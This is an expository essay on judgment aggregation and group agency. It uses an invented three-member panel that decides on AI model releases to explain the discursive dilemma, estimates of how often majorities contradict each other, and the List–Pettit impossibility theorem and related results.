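# When does a multi-stakeholder body governing AI act as one coherent agent?

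## What would it take for a committee to be an agent?

A multi-stakeholder body makes decisions through members from different kinds of organisation, such as companies, governments and civil society groups like charities and campaigns. Boards and councils of this sort now help to oversee artificial intelligence. Two fields are relevant to how they decide. The theory of judgment aggregation covers ways of combining several people's answers to a set of questions into one set of answers for the group. Philosophers of group agency study when an organised group has judgments and goals of its own, and acts on them, in something like the way a person does.

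An invented case can illustrate both. A release panel has three members, one each from a company, a government and a civil-society organisation. A developer has built a new AI model and has agreed not to publish it until the panel decides whether to delay the release. The panel's charter gives it the aim of keeping dangerous models away from the public without holding up harmless ones. Under the charter's test, the developer must delay the release if the model could do serious harm in the wrong hands and users can get past its safeguards. If either condition is not met, the release goes ahead. The members hear the evidence, argue and vote.

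Suppose the panel now announces that the model could do serious harm. This may be shorthand for a fact about its three members, such as that two of them think so. Or the panel itself may hold a view that will shape what it does next month, when a different official has taken the government seat and the developer returns with a revised model. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) starts from the same ambiguity in talk about firms. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might mean only that its managers, board members or shareholders intend it. List thinks that such talk is sometimes literally true, which other philosophers dispute. To decide whether it is true of a committee, we first need to know what would make it true of anything.

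### What an agent is

List defines an agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions within some environment. It has representational states, or beliefs in a broad sense, which encode how it takes things to be. It has motivational states, or desires and goals, which encode how it wants things to be. And it can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. In List's example, he goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. Human beings also have emotions, hopes and fears, but the definition does not require these, so a committee could qualify without them.

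The definition demands so little that a simple machine can meet it. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes a robot whose one goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. Its receptors scan the objects continually. When a bottle falls, the robot's internal state registers the change and guides its wheels, grips and levers until the bottle is upright again. The robot has to adjust as it goes, because bottles differ in size and shape and fall at different distances and in different directions. It meets all three of List's conditions because it has a state that tracks the bottle's position, a built-in goal, and the equipment to bring that position in line with the goal.

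A sunflower also moves reliably towards an end, keeping its face to the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call it an agent because it responds to only one kind of variation, the angle of the light. An agent has to pursue its goal across more significant changes of circumstance and adapt its behaviour to each. Pettit leaves it to intuition how much variation is enough, so the boundary is presumably a matter of degree. This matters for committees because some only ever deal with one kind of case.

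A set of links keeps the robot on course, and on Pettit's account, any agent must meet a standard of rationality on each. One link runs from evidence to attitudes. The agent must form its beliefs reliably, which Pettit calls epistemic rationality. The release panel should change its judgment about the model's safeguards if new tests show that users can strip them out in an afternoon, but not merely because the company has sent a more persuasive delegate.

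A group's attitudes must also fit together. Pettit describes an interconnected web of attitudes held together by habits of inference, so that a group that accepts some premises is disposed to accept what follows from them. If the panel held that both conditions for delay were met and also that the release should go ahead, it would fail this requirement, however good its evidence on each point. Attitudes are supposed to guide action, but whatever a body with contradictory attitudes does, it acts against something it holds, and nobody can predict from its attitudes what it will do.

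The last link, which Pettit calls practical rationality, runs from attitudes to action. A panel that concludes in favour of delay and then never sends the order has an opinion, of a sort, but the opinion does no work. (If a panel's only power were to publish advice, publishing it would still be an act in pursuit of the panel's aim, though one with much less grip on the world than stopping a release.)

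Pettit requires an agent to be reliable only when circumstances are normal by some independent criterion. The robot may misjudge where a bottle lies in bad light, or knock a glass to the floor at the table's edge instead of righting it, and still qualify. But he does insist that the pattern be no accident. A panel that secretly tosses a coin might get its first three cases right. It would have given the same answers if the evidence had supported the opposite ones, so the match is luck, and an outsider can't use it to predict the fourth case. An agent's good conduct has to hold up in situations that have not arisen, and Pettit adds that a group's has to hold up when its personnel change too. He borrows a word from decision theory and says that a group agent has a "kinematics", a settled basis for updating its attitudes as circumstances vary. The group may dissolve before it needs to update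 them, but there must be a fact about how it would have done so.

### Acting together, and keeping a record

A group agent is an organised group that forms its own judgments and goals and reliably acts on them. Many groups achieve things together without being group agents. In Pettit's example, a handful of strangers on a beach see a child in trouble in the water. Each wants the child saved, nobody can do it alone, and everyone can see that a human chain would reach far enough. They form the chain and bring the child in. The rescue is fully a joint action, with a common goal, a common plan and mutual reliance.

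The bathers had a plan for that moment, but they lacked what Pettit calls "a plan for making plans", a standing way of working out what to do across a range of cases. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff edge. One can only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have made. List draws a similar line. Workers on strike and villagers who band together to provide a public good act jointly and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individual workers and villagers. Joint action is often part of group agency, because organised groups depend on it, but it is not enough on its own.

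If three organisations, alarmed by one model, came together once to sign a letter asking its developer to wait, they would be in the same position as the bathers. The release panel differs because its charter fixes in advance an aim, a test and a way of deciding for each new model. The charter alone is not enough, because people do not coordinate automatically as ants or flocking birds do. A group agent exists only where its members knowingly play their parts and accept that the others will play theirs. Pettit calls this acquiescence and says it need not be voluntary. Someone who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still knowingly helps to make up the firm. By the same reasoning, a company that sits on the panel only because the law obliges it to can be a full part of a group agent, provided it does what the role requires.

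The members acquiesce in a voice, which is an agreed source of statements about what the group thinks and wants. This voice distinguishes a group agent from a forum that only records views. When a forum's secretary writes that two participants thought the model dangerous and one did not, the sentence describes attitudes they already held, so it can be wrong and can be corrected. Pettit compares a group agent's voice to an authority rather than a reporter, because when the voice ascribes an attitude to the group and members are ready to act accordingly, the attitude becomes the group's. A group agent therefore lacks an excuse that a person has. Someone who has reported her own intentions wrongly can plead that she misread herself, but the release panel cannot say that its ruling misreported its view, because it had no view until it ruled.

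A fairly practical way to tell whether a panel speaks as one body or is only a forum is to look at what its members do after a ruling. The panel speaks as one body if all of them, including any who voted against the ruling, treat it as binding whenever they act in the panel's name. If each member keeps following their own opinion instead, the panel is a forum, even if its procedures are formal.

The voice could in principle belong to one person. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that a company of merchants or a whole commonwealth could become an agent by letting a single spokesperson settle its purposes and beliefs. Pettit finds the model instructive but warns that the result may be one individual acting through other people rather than a group agent. If the government's delegate settled every question put to the release panel and the other two went along,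 it would be more accurate to call them the government's assistants than members of a group agent.

Disagreement is normal in a multi-stakeholder body, where the company and the civil-society organisation may want different things from AI. List is explicit that this does not count against agency. Members of a group agent can differ over its direction, objectives and methods, and some of those differences can become lasting power struggles, as long as an observer still needs to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. Quarrels inside the release panel are therefore not evidence against its agency, but they would become a problem if they affected its rulings so much that the only way to predict one was to find out who had attended.

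### Questions, judgments and decision rules

To go further, we need to say exactly how the members' opinions become the panel's. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009), an introductory review of the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. A judgment is a yes or no answer to a question, given by a member or by the panel. A yes to a proposition ordinarily means believing it true, but List notes that it can also mean wanting it to be true, which lets the same framework handle goals.

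The agenda is the set of questions on which the body must reach judgments. The release panel must judge whether the model could do serious harm in the wrong hands (*p*), whether users can get past its safeguards (*q*), and whether the developer should delay the release (*r*). In List's notation, where ¬ means "not", this agenda is {*p*, ¬*p*, *q*, ¬*q*, *r*, ¬*r*}. The charter also requires that *r* holds if and only if *p* and *q* both hold.

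That requirement makes these connected questions, meaning that the answers to some of them limit which answers to the others are consistent. Such connections are common in expert work. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) gives the example of a panel forecasting output per worker, the number of workers and gross domestic product. The third figure is the product of the first two, so a forecaster who has settled on those has also settled the third. Members may also disagree about the connection itself. The release panel's civil-society member might think the charter's test too lax and want a delay whenever a model could do serious harm, regardless of safeguards. Dietrich and List's framework can handle such a dispute by treating the choice of constraint as another question on the agenda.

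A set of judgments is consistent if all of them can be true together, and complete if it answers every question on the agenda. A member of the release panel who says yes to harm, yes to weak safeguards and no to delay is complete but inconsistent under the charter. One who says yes to harm and declines to answer the rest is consistent but incomplete. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight complete sets of answers, and the charter's test leaves four of them consistent:

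| Could the model do serious harm? | Can users get past its safeguards? | Should the developer delay the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

A decision rule is a procedure that turns the members' judgments into the body's judgments. (Economists and philosophers usually call it an "aggregation rule".) A familiar example is majority voting on each question. A body can also require two thirds or unanimity, though under a unanimity rule its judgments will often be incomplete, because a question that divides the members gets no answer. A dictatorship, in the technical sense, is a rule under which the body's judgments are always those of one fixed member. List also mentions the inverse dictatorship, which reverses all of one member's judgments. The rule can be unwritten. Dietrich and List treat it as a function from individual inputs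 to group outputs, which includes informal ways of settling things as well as ballots. So a committee that never votes and always "finds consensus" still has a decision rule if its members' views determine its conclusions, though it may have trouble stating the rule.

Rules differ in their responsiveness, the degree to which the body's judgments follow those of its members, question by question and with equal weight. "Question by question" means that the panel's answer on safeguards should depend only on what the members think about safeguards. "Equal weight" means that if the company and the government swapped all their answers, the panel's answers should stay the same. Majority voting satisfies both conditions, while a dictatorship satisfies only the first. A standing order to delay every model, whatever the members think, would also satisfy both, so responsiveness must also require that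 the members' judgments make a difference.

Responsiveness matters particularly to a multi-stakeholder body, because the point of giving seats to different kinds of organisation is that each should count. Agency also requires coherence, which means that the body's judgments and goals are consistent, stay so over time, and guide what it does. The body cannot be coherent if its decision rule keeps producing contradictions. Consistency alone is easy to achieve. If each of the three members holds one of the four sets of answers in the table, the panel could face 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Any rule that assigns one of the same four sets to each combination will keep the panel consistent and complete on these questions, and there are 4⁶⁴ such rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Three of them are dictatorships, and most of the others are arbitrary lists that no member would have a reason to accept.

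## How can members who are each consistent produce an inconsistent body?

The release panel's three members can combine their answers in 64 ways, and in 58 of them majority voting on each question gives a consistent result. Here is one of the other six:

| | Could the model do serious harm? (*p*) | Can users get past its safeguards? (*q*) | Should the developer delay the release? (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
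| Government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes | No | No |
| Civil society | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The charter requires a delay if and only if the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands and its safeguards are inadequate. Each member applies this rule correctly. The government's delegate thinks that both conditions hold, so she votes for a delay. The company's delegate accepts that the model would be dangerous but trusts the safeguards, and votes against. The civil-society delegate has seen the safeguards fail but doubts that an attacker would gain much, and also votes against. The panel therefore finds by two votes to one that each condition holds, but rejects the required delay by the same margin.

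The panel can be inconsistent because a different majority decides each question. The government and the company carry the vote on harm, the government and civil society carry the vote on safeguards, and the company and civil society vote down the delay. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each contains more than half the group. So when majorities accept two propositions, at least one member accepts both, and if that member is consistent, the two propositions cannot contradict each other. But three majorities may not all share a member. Here, no member agrees with all three of the panel's decisions, so the members' individual consistency does not guarantee that those decisions are consistent together.

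Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments when an agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. List calls a set minimally inconsistent if its propositions cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were dropped. Under the charter, "the model could do serious harm", "users can get past its safeguards" and "the developer should not delay" form such a set. A body that answers a single question, or several unconnected ones, can safely vote by majority.

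The panel now faces a choice known as the discursive dilemma. It can stand by its findings on the two conditions and delay a release that two of its three members support, or it can allow the release and give up any claim to have settled the reasons.

Inconsistent findings are a problem for a panel that has to rule in its own name, but not for a body that only records opinions. A reader of *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the problem, objected that there is no single majority, because different people make it up each time. That is true, and it is a complete answer for a body that only records opinions, which can consistently report that two members think the model dangerous, two think the safeguards weak, and one wants a delay. But if someone harmed by the model asks why the panel allowed its release, the panel's own findings support the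 complaint.

### From a contract case to a general problem

Vacca published a similar example in 1921, as List notes, but the modern discussion started in American law. Most writers on judgment aggregation credit Kornhauser and Sager (1986) with identifying the paradox. These two legal scholars complained that theories of appeal courts ignored the fact that judges decide as a group. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, instead finds the paradox first in an article that Kornhauser wrote alone in 1992, and the now standard illustration in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993).

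In one example, three judges hear a contract dispute. Under the law, the defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both a valid contract and a breach, another finds only a valid contract, and the third finds only a breach. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the case as a whole, but the plaintiff wins if they vote on each issue and then apply the law. This conflict between the two voting methods is Kornhauser and Sager's doctrinal paradox.

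Mongin points out that there is a decent argument for each method. A vote on the whole case respects the conclusion each judge would have reached alone, while a vote on the issues makes sure that the court's ruling rests on the kind of reasons the law allows. Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges choose the method in each case by a "metavote", after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more.

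Pettit and Brennan, in separate 2001 papers, and then List and Pettit in 2002, argued that courts were only one instance of a wider problem, which Pettit named the "discursive dilemma". According to Mongin, the new contribution was the definition, since anyone could see that a review panel or a political party might split as the judges did. Kornhauser and Sager had defined the paradox as a disagreement between two methods, which makes sense only where a fixed doctrine separates the issues from the verdict. List and Pettit treated the doctrine as one more proposition for the group to vote on, and defined the problem as a contradiction among all the propositions that majorities accept. Their definition doesn't require a doctrine, and nobody has to say which questions are premises (the reasons) and which is the conclusion.

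Suppose the release panel had no charter. Its members vote on whether the model could do serious harm, whether a model that could do serious harm should be delayed, and whether to delay this one. The government's delegate votes yes on all three. The company's delegate agrees that the model could do serious harm but denies that this alone justifies a delay, and votes against delaying it. The civil-society delegate thinks serious harm would justify a delay but doubts this model could cause it, and also votes against delaying it. Majorities now hold that the model could do serious harm, that such models should be delayed, and that this one should not be, a contradiction that arises without any outside rule. List gives a parallel case in which a government votes on whether it can afford a deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can, and whether it should spend more on health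 care.

Changing the charter would not remove the problem either. If it required a delay when *either* condition held, one member might accept only the first condition, another only the second, and the third neither. The panel would then vote for a delay while rejecting both conditions. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) gives a case with three conditions, all necessary, in which each of three people rejects a different one. Every condition wins by two votes to one, yet all three people reject the conclusion.

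Mongin thinks the general version also lost something, because judges do not vote on contract law when they decide a contract case. The doctrine may not even be a proposition that someone could believe or deny, since it works more like a command. The same goes for the mandate of a multi-stakeholder body that cannot amend it, so the older courtroom version describes the release panel rather well. The general version suits bodies that debate their own tests as they go, which is probably more common when the subject is new.

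### How often do majorities contradict one another?

It is hard to find out how often majorities clash in practice. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, attribute this to a lack of data, because the typical cases are rare, private and high-stakes. Some voting methods also hide the clash. If the release panel voted only on the delay and published only the result, outsiders would not learn that its majorities on the two conditions supported the opposite decision. Most estimates therefore come from probability theory.

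In List's model, each member independently holds one of the four consistent sets of answers, with probabilities that are the same for every member. In a panel of three, the majorities contradict each other only if one member accepts both conditions, one accepts only *p*, and one accepts only *q*. If two or more accepted both, a majority would support delay and there would be no contradiction. If nobody accepted both, majorities for *p* and *q* would require two members each, with no overlap, and the panel has only three. If these three sets of answers have probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance of a contradiction is 6*abc*, because three people can fill the three roles in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

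When all four sets of answers are equally likely, this comes to 6 × (1/4)³ = 6/64, or 9.4%, which matches the 0.0938 in List's table. In a very large body the chance rises to 25%. Each condition has an even chance of winning a majority, so both win in a quarter of cases. Only about a quarter of the members accept both, so a majority almost never supports delay, and nearly all the cases where both conditions win are contradictions.

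Equal likelihood is a strange assumption about people who have looked at evidence. Suppose instead that each member accepts each condition with probability 0.6, independently of their answer on the other. Then we expect 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of members to accept both conditions, 24% to accept only *p* and 24% to accept only *q*. A three-member body contradicts itself if it has one member of each of these kinds, and the chance of that is 6 × 0.36 × 0.24 × 0.24, or about 12.4%. As the body grows, the actual shares settle near the expected ones, so about 60% of members support each condition but only about 36% want a delay, and the chance of a contradiction approaches 100%.

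This agrees with List's general result for two conditions. As the body grows, the chance of inconsistency approaches 1 whenever the probability that a member accepts each condition is between 0.5 and √0.5, or about 0.71. Below that range most members reject each condition, and above it most accept both. The upper limit rises to 0.79 for three conditions and 0.84 for four. The next table applies his formula to bodies of different sizes, and the last column shows one of his cases in which a slim majority accepts both conditions.

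| Members | All four sets of answers equally likely | Each condition accepted with probability 0.6 | 55% accept both conditions, 20% only *p*, 20% only *q*, 5% neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| 11 | 21.6% | 40.2% | 29.9% |
| 51 | 25.0% | 84% | 23.6% |
| Limit | 25% | 100% | 0% |

List interprets a figure like 0.6 as competence, meaning a member's chance of judging a condition correctly. A large body of moderately competent members will almost certainly contradict itself when both conditions hold, which is when a delay is the right decision, but almost certainly won't when one of them does not hold.

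Economists have long studied Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List (2006) puts the frequency of such cycles at about 8.8% for a large group with all inputs equally likely, compared with 25% for the discursive dilemma with two conditions. If every possible distribution of opinion is equally likely instead, the discursive dilemma's frequency falls to 12.5%, still about twice that of cycles under the same assumption. List notes that these figures do not prove that discursive dilemmas are common in real life.

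The closest List comes to offering field evidence is a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot. They found that fewer than 6% of the voters they sampled supported the combination that won, so the package would presumably have lost if there had been a further vote on it as a whole. This was not quite a discursive dilemma, because nobody voted on a conclusion that followed from the three propositions.

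All the percentages above assume that members are interchangeable, which poorly describes a body whose members come from different kinds of organisation. For three interchangeable members, the chance of a contradiction, 6*abc*, is at most 22.2%, reached when *a*, *b* and *c* are each one third. But suppose each delegate on the release panel has a 70% chance of giving their answers in the first table and a 10% chance of giving each of the other three consistent sets. The chance of a contradiction is then about 37%. Delegates with steady but differing outlooks can therefore produce contradictions much more often than List's model allows.

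A different kind of dependence makes an inconsistent result less likely. People who think a model is dangerous may well distrust its safeguards too. If 60% of members still accept each condition but 50% accept both, only 10% accept *p* alone and 10% *q* alone, and the chance that three members produce an inconsistent result drops from 12.4% to 3%. That chance depends on how many members accept one condition and reject the other, and List notes that it falls to zero when the two answers always go together.

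Liu and Xia drop the assumption of interchangeable members. In their model, members' underlying positions can differ and be related in any way, with some independent noise in each person's vote. The model also allows any number of conditions and any link between them and the conclusion. They prove, under mild assumptions, that as the body grows, the highest possible chance of a contradiction is zero throughout, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members, or stays above some fixed level. The lowest possible chance also follows one of these four patterns. The result provides conditions for telling the cases apart instead of a single forecast, but it is less useful for a committee of seven because it describes what happens as membership grows.

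### Diverse bodies and polarised bodies

Real committees usually face more than three connected questions. Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, simulated groups of 51 artificial agents voting on 20 propositions. In each run, the program generated a web of arguments linking the propositions and gave every agent a set of yes-or-no answers consistent with all the arguments. The webs had five densities, with the loosest allowing 4,096 consistent sets of answers and the tightest allowing 16. The program then took a majority vote on each proposition and checked whether the results were consistent. They ran the simulation 10,798 times for groups of varying diversity and 10,722 times for groups of varying polarisation.

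They measured diversity by sorting the agents into clusters of similar opinion and subtracting the sum of the clusters' squared shares from one. This is the chance that two agents picked at random (allowing for the same one twice) belong to different clusters. If each of the release panel's three members formed a separate cluster, the panel would score 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or two thirds. They measured polarisation by how unevenly the distances between agents' opinions were spread. It is highest when a group splits into two camps that agree on everything internally and on nothing with each other.

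| Score | Inconsistent groups, by diversity | Inconsistent groups, by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 18% | 72% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 56% | 70% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 71% | 21% |

The risk that consistent members will produce an inconsistent body rises steadily with their diversity. Kopecky and Betz's main finding is that polarisation has no such effect. This holds for strongly polarised groups, but moderately polarised groups contradicted themselves in about seven out of ten runs.

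Kopecky and Betz explain why polarised groups do well by pointing to large clusters whose members agree on most questions but not all. Such a cluster can settle many of the votes by itself, and because its members are each consistent, the answers they share are consistent too. In a diverse group, a new coalition forms on each question, as on the release panel. A majority with identical views would also give consistent verdicts, but only 15% of the polarisation runs had one.

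Founders of multi-stakeholder bodies often seek this variety of outlook, so the result should worry them a little. Still, it does not justify recruiting people who agree, and Kopecky and Betz do not recommend doing so. In a strongly polarised body, the larger camp can win nearly every vote, and few founders would accept consistency on those terms. Drawing members from many sectors also does not guarantee that their judgments will vary. A council drawn from a dozen sectors might divide into two blocs, for and against faster release, and would then behave more like the polarised groups.

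The percentages are not forecasts for real committees. Kopecky and Betz chose how many groups to sample at each level of diversity, and real bodies may cluster at one end of that range. Their agents answer every question, whereas human delegates may abstain on matters outside their expertise. The agents also agree on which arguments are valid, and delegates from rival organisations often don't. Most importantly, the agents never talk to each other. Kopecky and Betz suspect that some ways of deliberating would help a group become more consistent, but their model can't test this. Their results do suggest that having more shared arguments is not enough, because even at the highest density, with only 16 acceptable sets of answers left, a clear majority of the highly diverse groups still contradicted themselves.

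## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

The release panel could try to avoid its contradiction by replacing majority voting with another decision rule. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no rule can rule out such contradictions while keeping a few of majority voting's attractive properties. Their theorem applies to any body that has at least two members and an agenda containing two independent propositions, *p* and *q*, and the proposition that both are true. The panel's agenda qualifies because its charter makes "the developer should delay" (*r*) true exactly when *p* and *q* are both true.

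To state the theorem, number the members from 1 to *n*. Let *J*₁ be the set of propositions that member 1 accepts, *J*₂ the set that member 2 accepts, and so on. The decision rule *F* turns these into the body's own set of judgments, *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ). List, in his review of the field, puts four conditions on *F*:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of consistent and complete answers that members might give. | *F* is defined for every (*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) in which each *J*ᵢ is consistent and complete. |
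| Collective rationality | The body's own answers are always consistent and complete. | *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) is always consistent and complete. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member gave which set of answers. | *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) = *F*(*J*₁′, …, *J*ₙ′) whenever the second list is a reordering of the first. |
| Systematicity | If the same members accept two propositions, the body treats both alike, whatever they are about. | There is a single function *f* such that the body accepts a proposition φ if and only if *f*(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member *i* accepts φ and 0 if not. |

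No decision rule meets all four.

### Why would a multi-stakeholder body want these conditions?

Universal domain is hard to reject. A panel that told its civil-society delegate which views she could bring would not be consulting civil society. The condition is also modest, since it requires the rule to work only for members whose own views are consistent. List and Pettit point out that this makes their theorem stronger, because inconsistent members could only add to the difficulty. Briefing delegates better would therefore not solve the problem.

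Collective rationality requires a group's judgments to be consistent, which agency also requires, and complete, meaning that the group answers every question. Completeness is perhaps the easier requirement to give up in general, but the panel exists to decide whether a release goes ahead, and until it decides, the developer has no ruling to follow.

Anonymity gives the seats equal weight. In List and Pettit's view, the size of a majority may matter, but not who belongs to it. Some bodies give one member a veto or extra votes, and the theorem as it stands does not apply to them.

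Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means deciding question by question, as responsiveness requires. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, reports a practical argument for independence, that it prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the answer to one question by adding or removing others. Neutrality means applying the same standard to every proposition. If two votes are enough to find that a model is dangerous, two votes must also be enough to find that it is not, or that its release should go ahead.

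Neutrality is the hardest condition to defend. List and Pettit admit that systematicity is more controversial than the other conditions, and Mongin sees little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it. A panel might sensibly require more votes to stop a release than to allow one, or the reverse. But the company and the civil-society organisation would probably disagree about which decision should need more votes, and applying the same standard to both avoids taking sides. Neutrality also rules out the standing order to delay every model, which independence and anonymity would allow.

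### The proof

Systematicity requires that whether the body accepts a proposition depend only on which members accept it. Anonymity requires that swapping members make no difference, so under both conditions only the number of supporters can matter. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the body must accept both or reject both.

It is now enough to find one combination of answers that defeats every such rule. Pick a whole number *m* between *n*/2 and 2*n*/3, inclusive, and divide the members like this:

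| Number of members | *p* | *q* | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* − *m* | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2*m* − *n* | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2*m* − *n* | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2*n* − 3*m* | No | No | Yes |
| **Supporters** | ***m*** | ***m*** | ***m*** |

The sizes of the four groups add up to *n*, and the limits on *m* ensure that none is negative. A suitable *m* exists whenever there are at least two members, such as *n*/2 when *n* is even and (*n* + 1)/2 when *n* is odd.

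Each member is consistent, so universal domain requires the rule to handle this case. Each of the three propositions has *m* supporters, so the body must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all of them, it holds that *p* and *q* are true and that they are not both true. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, so it holds that *p* and *q* are false and that both are true. Either way it contradicts itself, which collective rationality forbids.

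With *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, the group sizes are 1, 1, 1 and 0. This is the release panel's original split, except that "the developer should not delay" replaces "not both". With five members and *m* = 3, the sizes are 2, 1, 1 and 1. List and Pettit stress that the impossibility does not depend on tied votes, since the theorem also holds for odd numbers of members.

For a panel of three, we can check every candidate. A rule that only counts supporters has to say whether a proposition wins with 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them. A proposition with two supporters has a negation with one, and exactly one of the pair must win. The same goes for three and none. That leaves four rules, under which a proposition wins with:

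- two or three supporters (majority voting)
- none or one (the minority always wins)
- one or three
- none or two.

Given the panel's split, the first and last rules accept harm, weak safeguards and no delay, while the other two reject all three. So 4⁶⁴ rules would keep the panel consistent and complete, but none of them treats all its members alike and all its propositions alike.

### Safe and unsafe agendas

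Majority voting among members with consistent views can produce a contradiction only if the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. Given such a set, three members produce a contradiction if each rejects a different proposition and accepts the rest, because every proposition in the set then gets at least two votes.

An agenda of connected questions can still be safe for majority voting. Suppose the panel grades a model's risk by voting on whether it is at least moderate, at least high, and critical. These questions are connected because a critical risk is also at least high, and a high risk is also at least moderate. But every possible contradiction involves just two answers, such as "critical" and "not high". If the company thinks the risk is moderate, the government high and civil society critical, the panel votes 3–0 for at least moderate, 2–1 for at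 least high and 2–1 against critical. The panel therefore grades the risk high, which is the middle member's view.

Now suppose the panel's charter requires it to appoint exactly one of three laboratories, A, B or C, to test the model, and the panel votes yes or no on each. It can consistently reject any two, but not all three, so the three rejections form a minimally inconsistent set. If each delegate backs a different laboratory, the panel rejects all three by two votes to one, which its charter forbids. This agenda also has three questions, so the difference comes from the connections between the questions rather than their number.

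### Giving up more conditions

Giving some members more votes than others barely helps a body avoid the impossibility result. As List reports, Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that if we drop anonymity from List and Pettit's theorem and keep its other conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships.

Later theorems also drop neutrality. They keep independence and add a mild requirement called unanimity preservation, under which the body must accept whatever all its members accept. For some agendas, dictatorships are still the only rules that qualify, and the choice of laboratory shows why.

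Suppose the company backs A, the government B and civil society C. The rule must appoint one of them, say A. By independence, A must then win whenever the company is its only supporter. That includes the case where the other two both back C, so C loses whenever those two are its only supporters. If the company then switches to B while the others stay with C, C still loses and A has no supporters, so B must win. Similar steps show that the company alone can also make C win.

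Having an ally can't hurt the company either. Suppose the company and the government both back A, but B wins with only civil society's support. If the government then switched to C, the company's support would still secure A and civil society's would still secure B, so the panel would have to appoint both laboratories, which is impossible. The company's choice therefore always wins. If the rule had picked B or C at the start, one of the other delegates would have been the dictator.

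Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, identified exactly which agendas have this effect. Their main condition, which Nehring and Puppe had introduced earlier, is that a chain of inferences must lead from every answer to every other. Each step may rely on other answers as background. Mongin calls such agendas path-connected. For example, appointing A means rejecting B, and rejecting B means appointing C if A is also rejected. Appointing C means rejecting A, and the chain continues through the rest of the six possible answers and back to appointing A.

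On the release panel's own agenda, by contrast, the charter lets a "no" on one question force a "no" on another but never a "yes". The panel can therefore use a rule that accepts a proposition among *p*, *q* and *r* only if every member does, and otherwise rejects it. The members unanimously favour a delay exactly when they unanimously accept both conditions, so the panel never contradicts itself. Dokow and Holzman report that every rule satisfying independence and unanimity preservation here works this way, though some count only a fixed group of members. The unanimity rule is a counterexample to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, which lists the equivalent court agenda among those that allow only dictatorships under these conditions.

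This escape can fail if the charter is amended. Suppose an amendment requires the panel to publish a warning whenever at least one of the two conditions holds. If one of the three delegates accepts only *p* and the other two accept only *q*, all three want a warning, but neither condition has unanimous support. The panel would issue a warning while rejecting both possible grounds for it. Dokow and Holzman's theorem shows that only a dictatorship can avoid this inconsistency while keeping independence and unanimity preservation.

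Letting the delegates vote on the charter's test has the same effect. Mongin compares a court that takes the law as given with one whose judges also vote on the law, and only the second has a path-connected agenda. A body that debates its own mandate, as new AI bodies may well do, therefore has fewer usable rules than one that applies a mandate set from outside.

The unanimity rule works only because it makes "no" much easier to reach than "yes". A rule is unbiased if the body's answer to a question flips whenever all its members flip theirs. *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) showed that for most standard agendas, including the release panel's, the only unbiased rules that preserve unanimity are dictatorships. So a panel that decides question by question must either favour one side on at least one question or leave everything to one delegate. This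 choice is awkward for a body that rules on AI releases, since the unanimity rule, by favouring "no" on every question, lets any single delegate prevent a delay.

Dokow and Holzman found one exception among path-connected agendas. Suppose the questions are whether a model is dangerous, whether its developer classified it as dangerous, and whether the developer classified it correctly. The third answer is "yes" exactly when the first two match. A panel of three can stay consistent by accepting a proposition when an odd number of members accept it. But under this rule, a member who switches from "no" to "yes" can change the panel's answer from "yes" to "no". Dokow and Holzman consider the rule unattractive. Nehring and Puppe's version of the theorem excludes such rules by requiring that extra support never cause an accepted proposition to be rejected.

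*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's results to rules that may overrule even a unanimous body, so this line of research doesn't depend on unanimity preservation either. A version of the main proofs exists in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

### Do numerical estimates avoid the problem?

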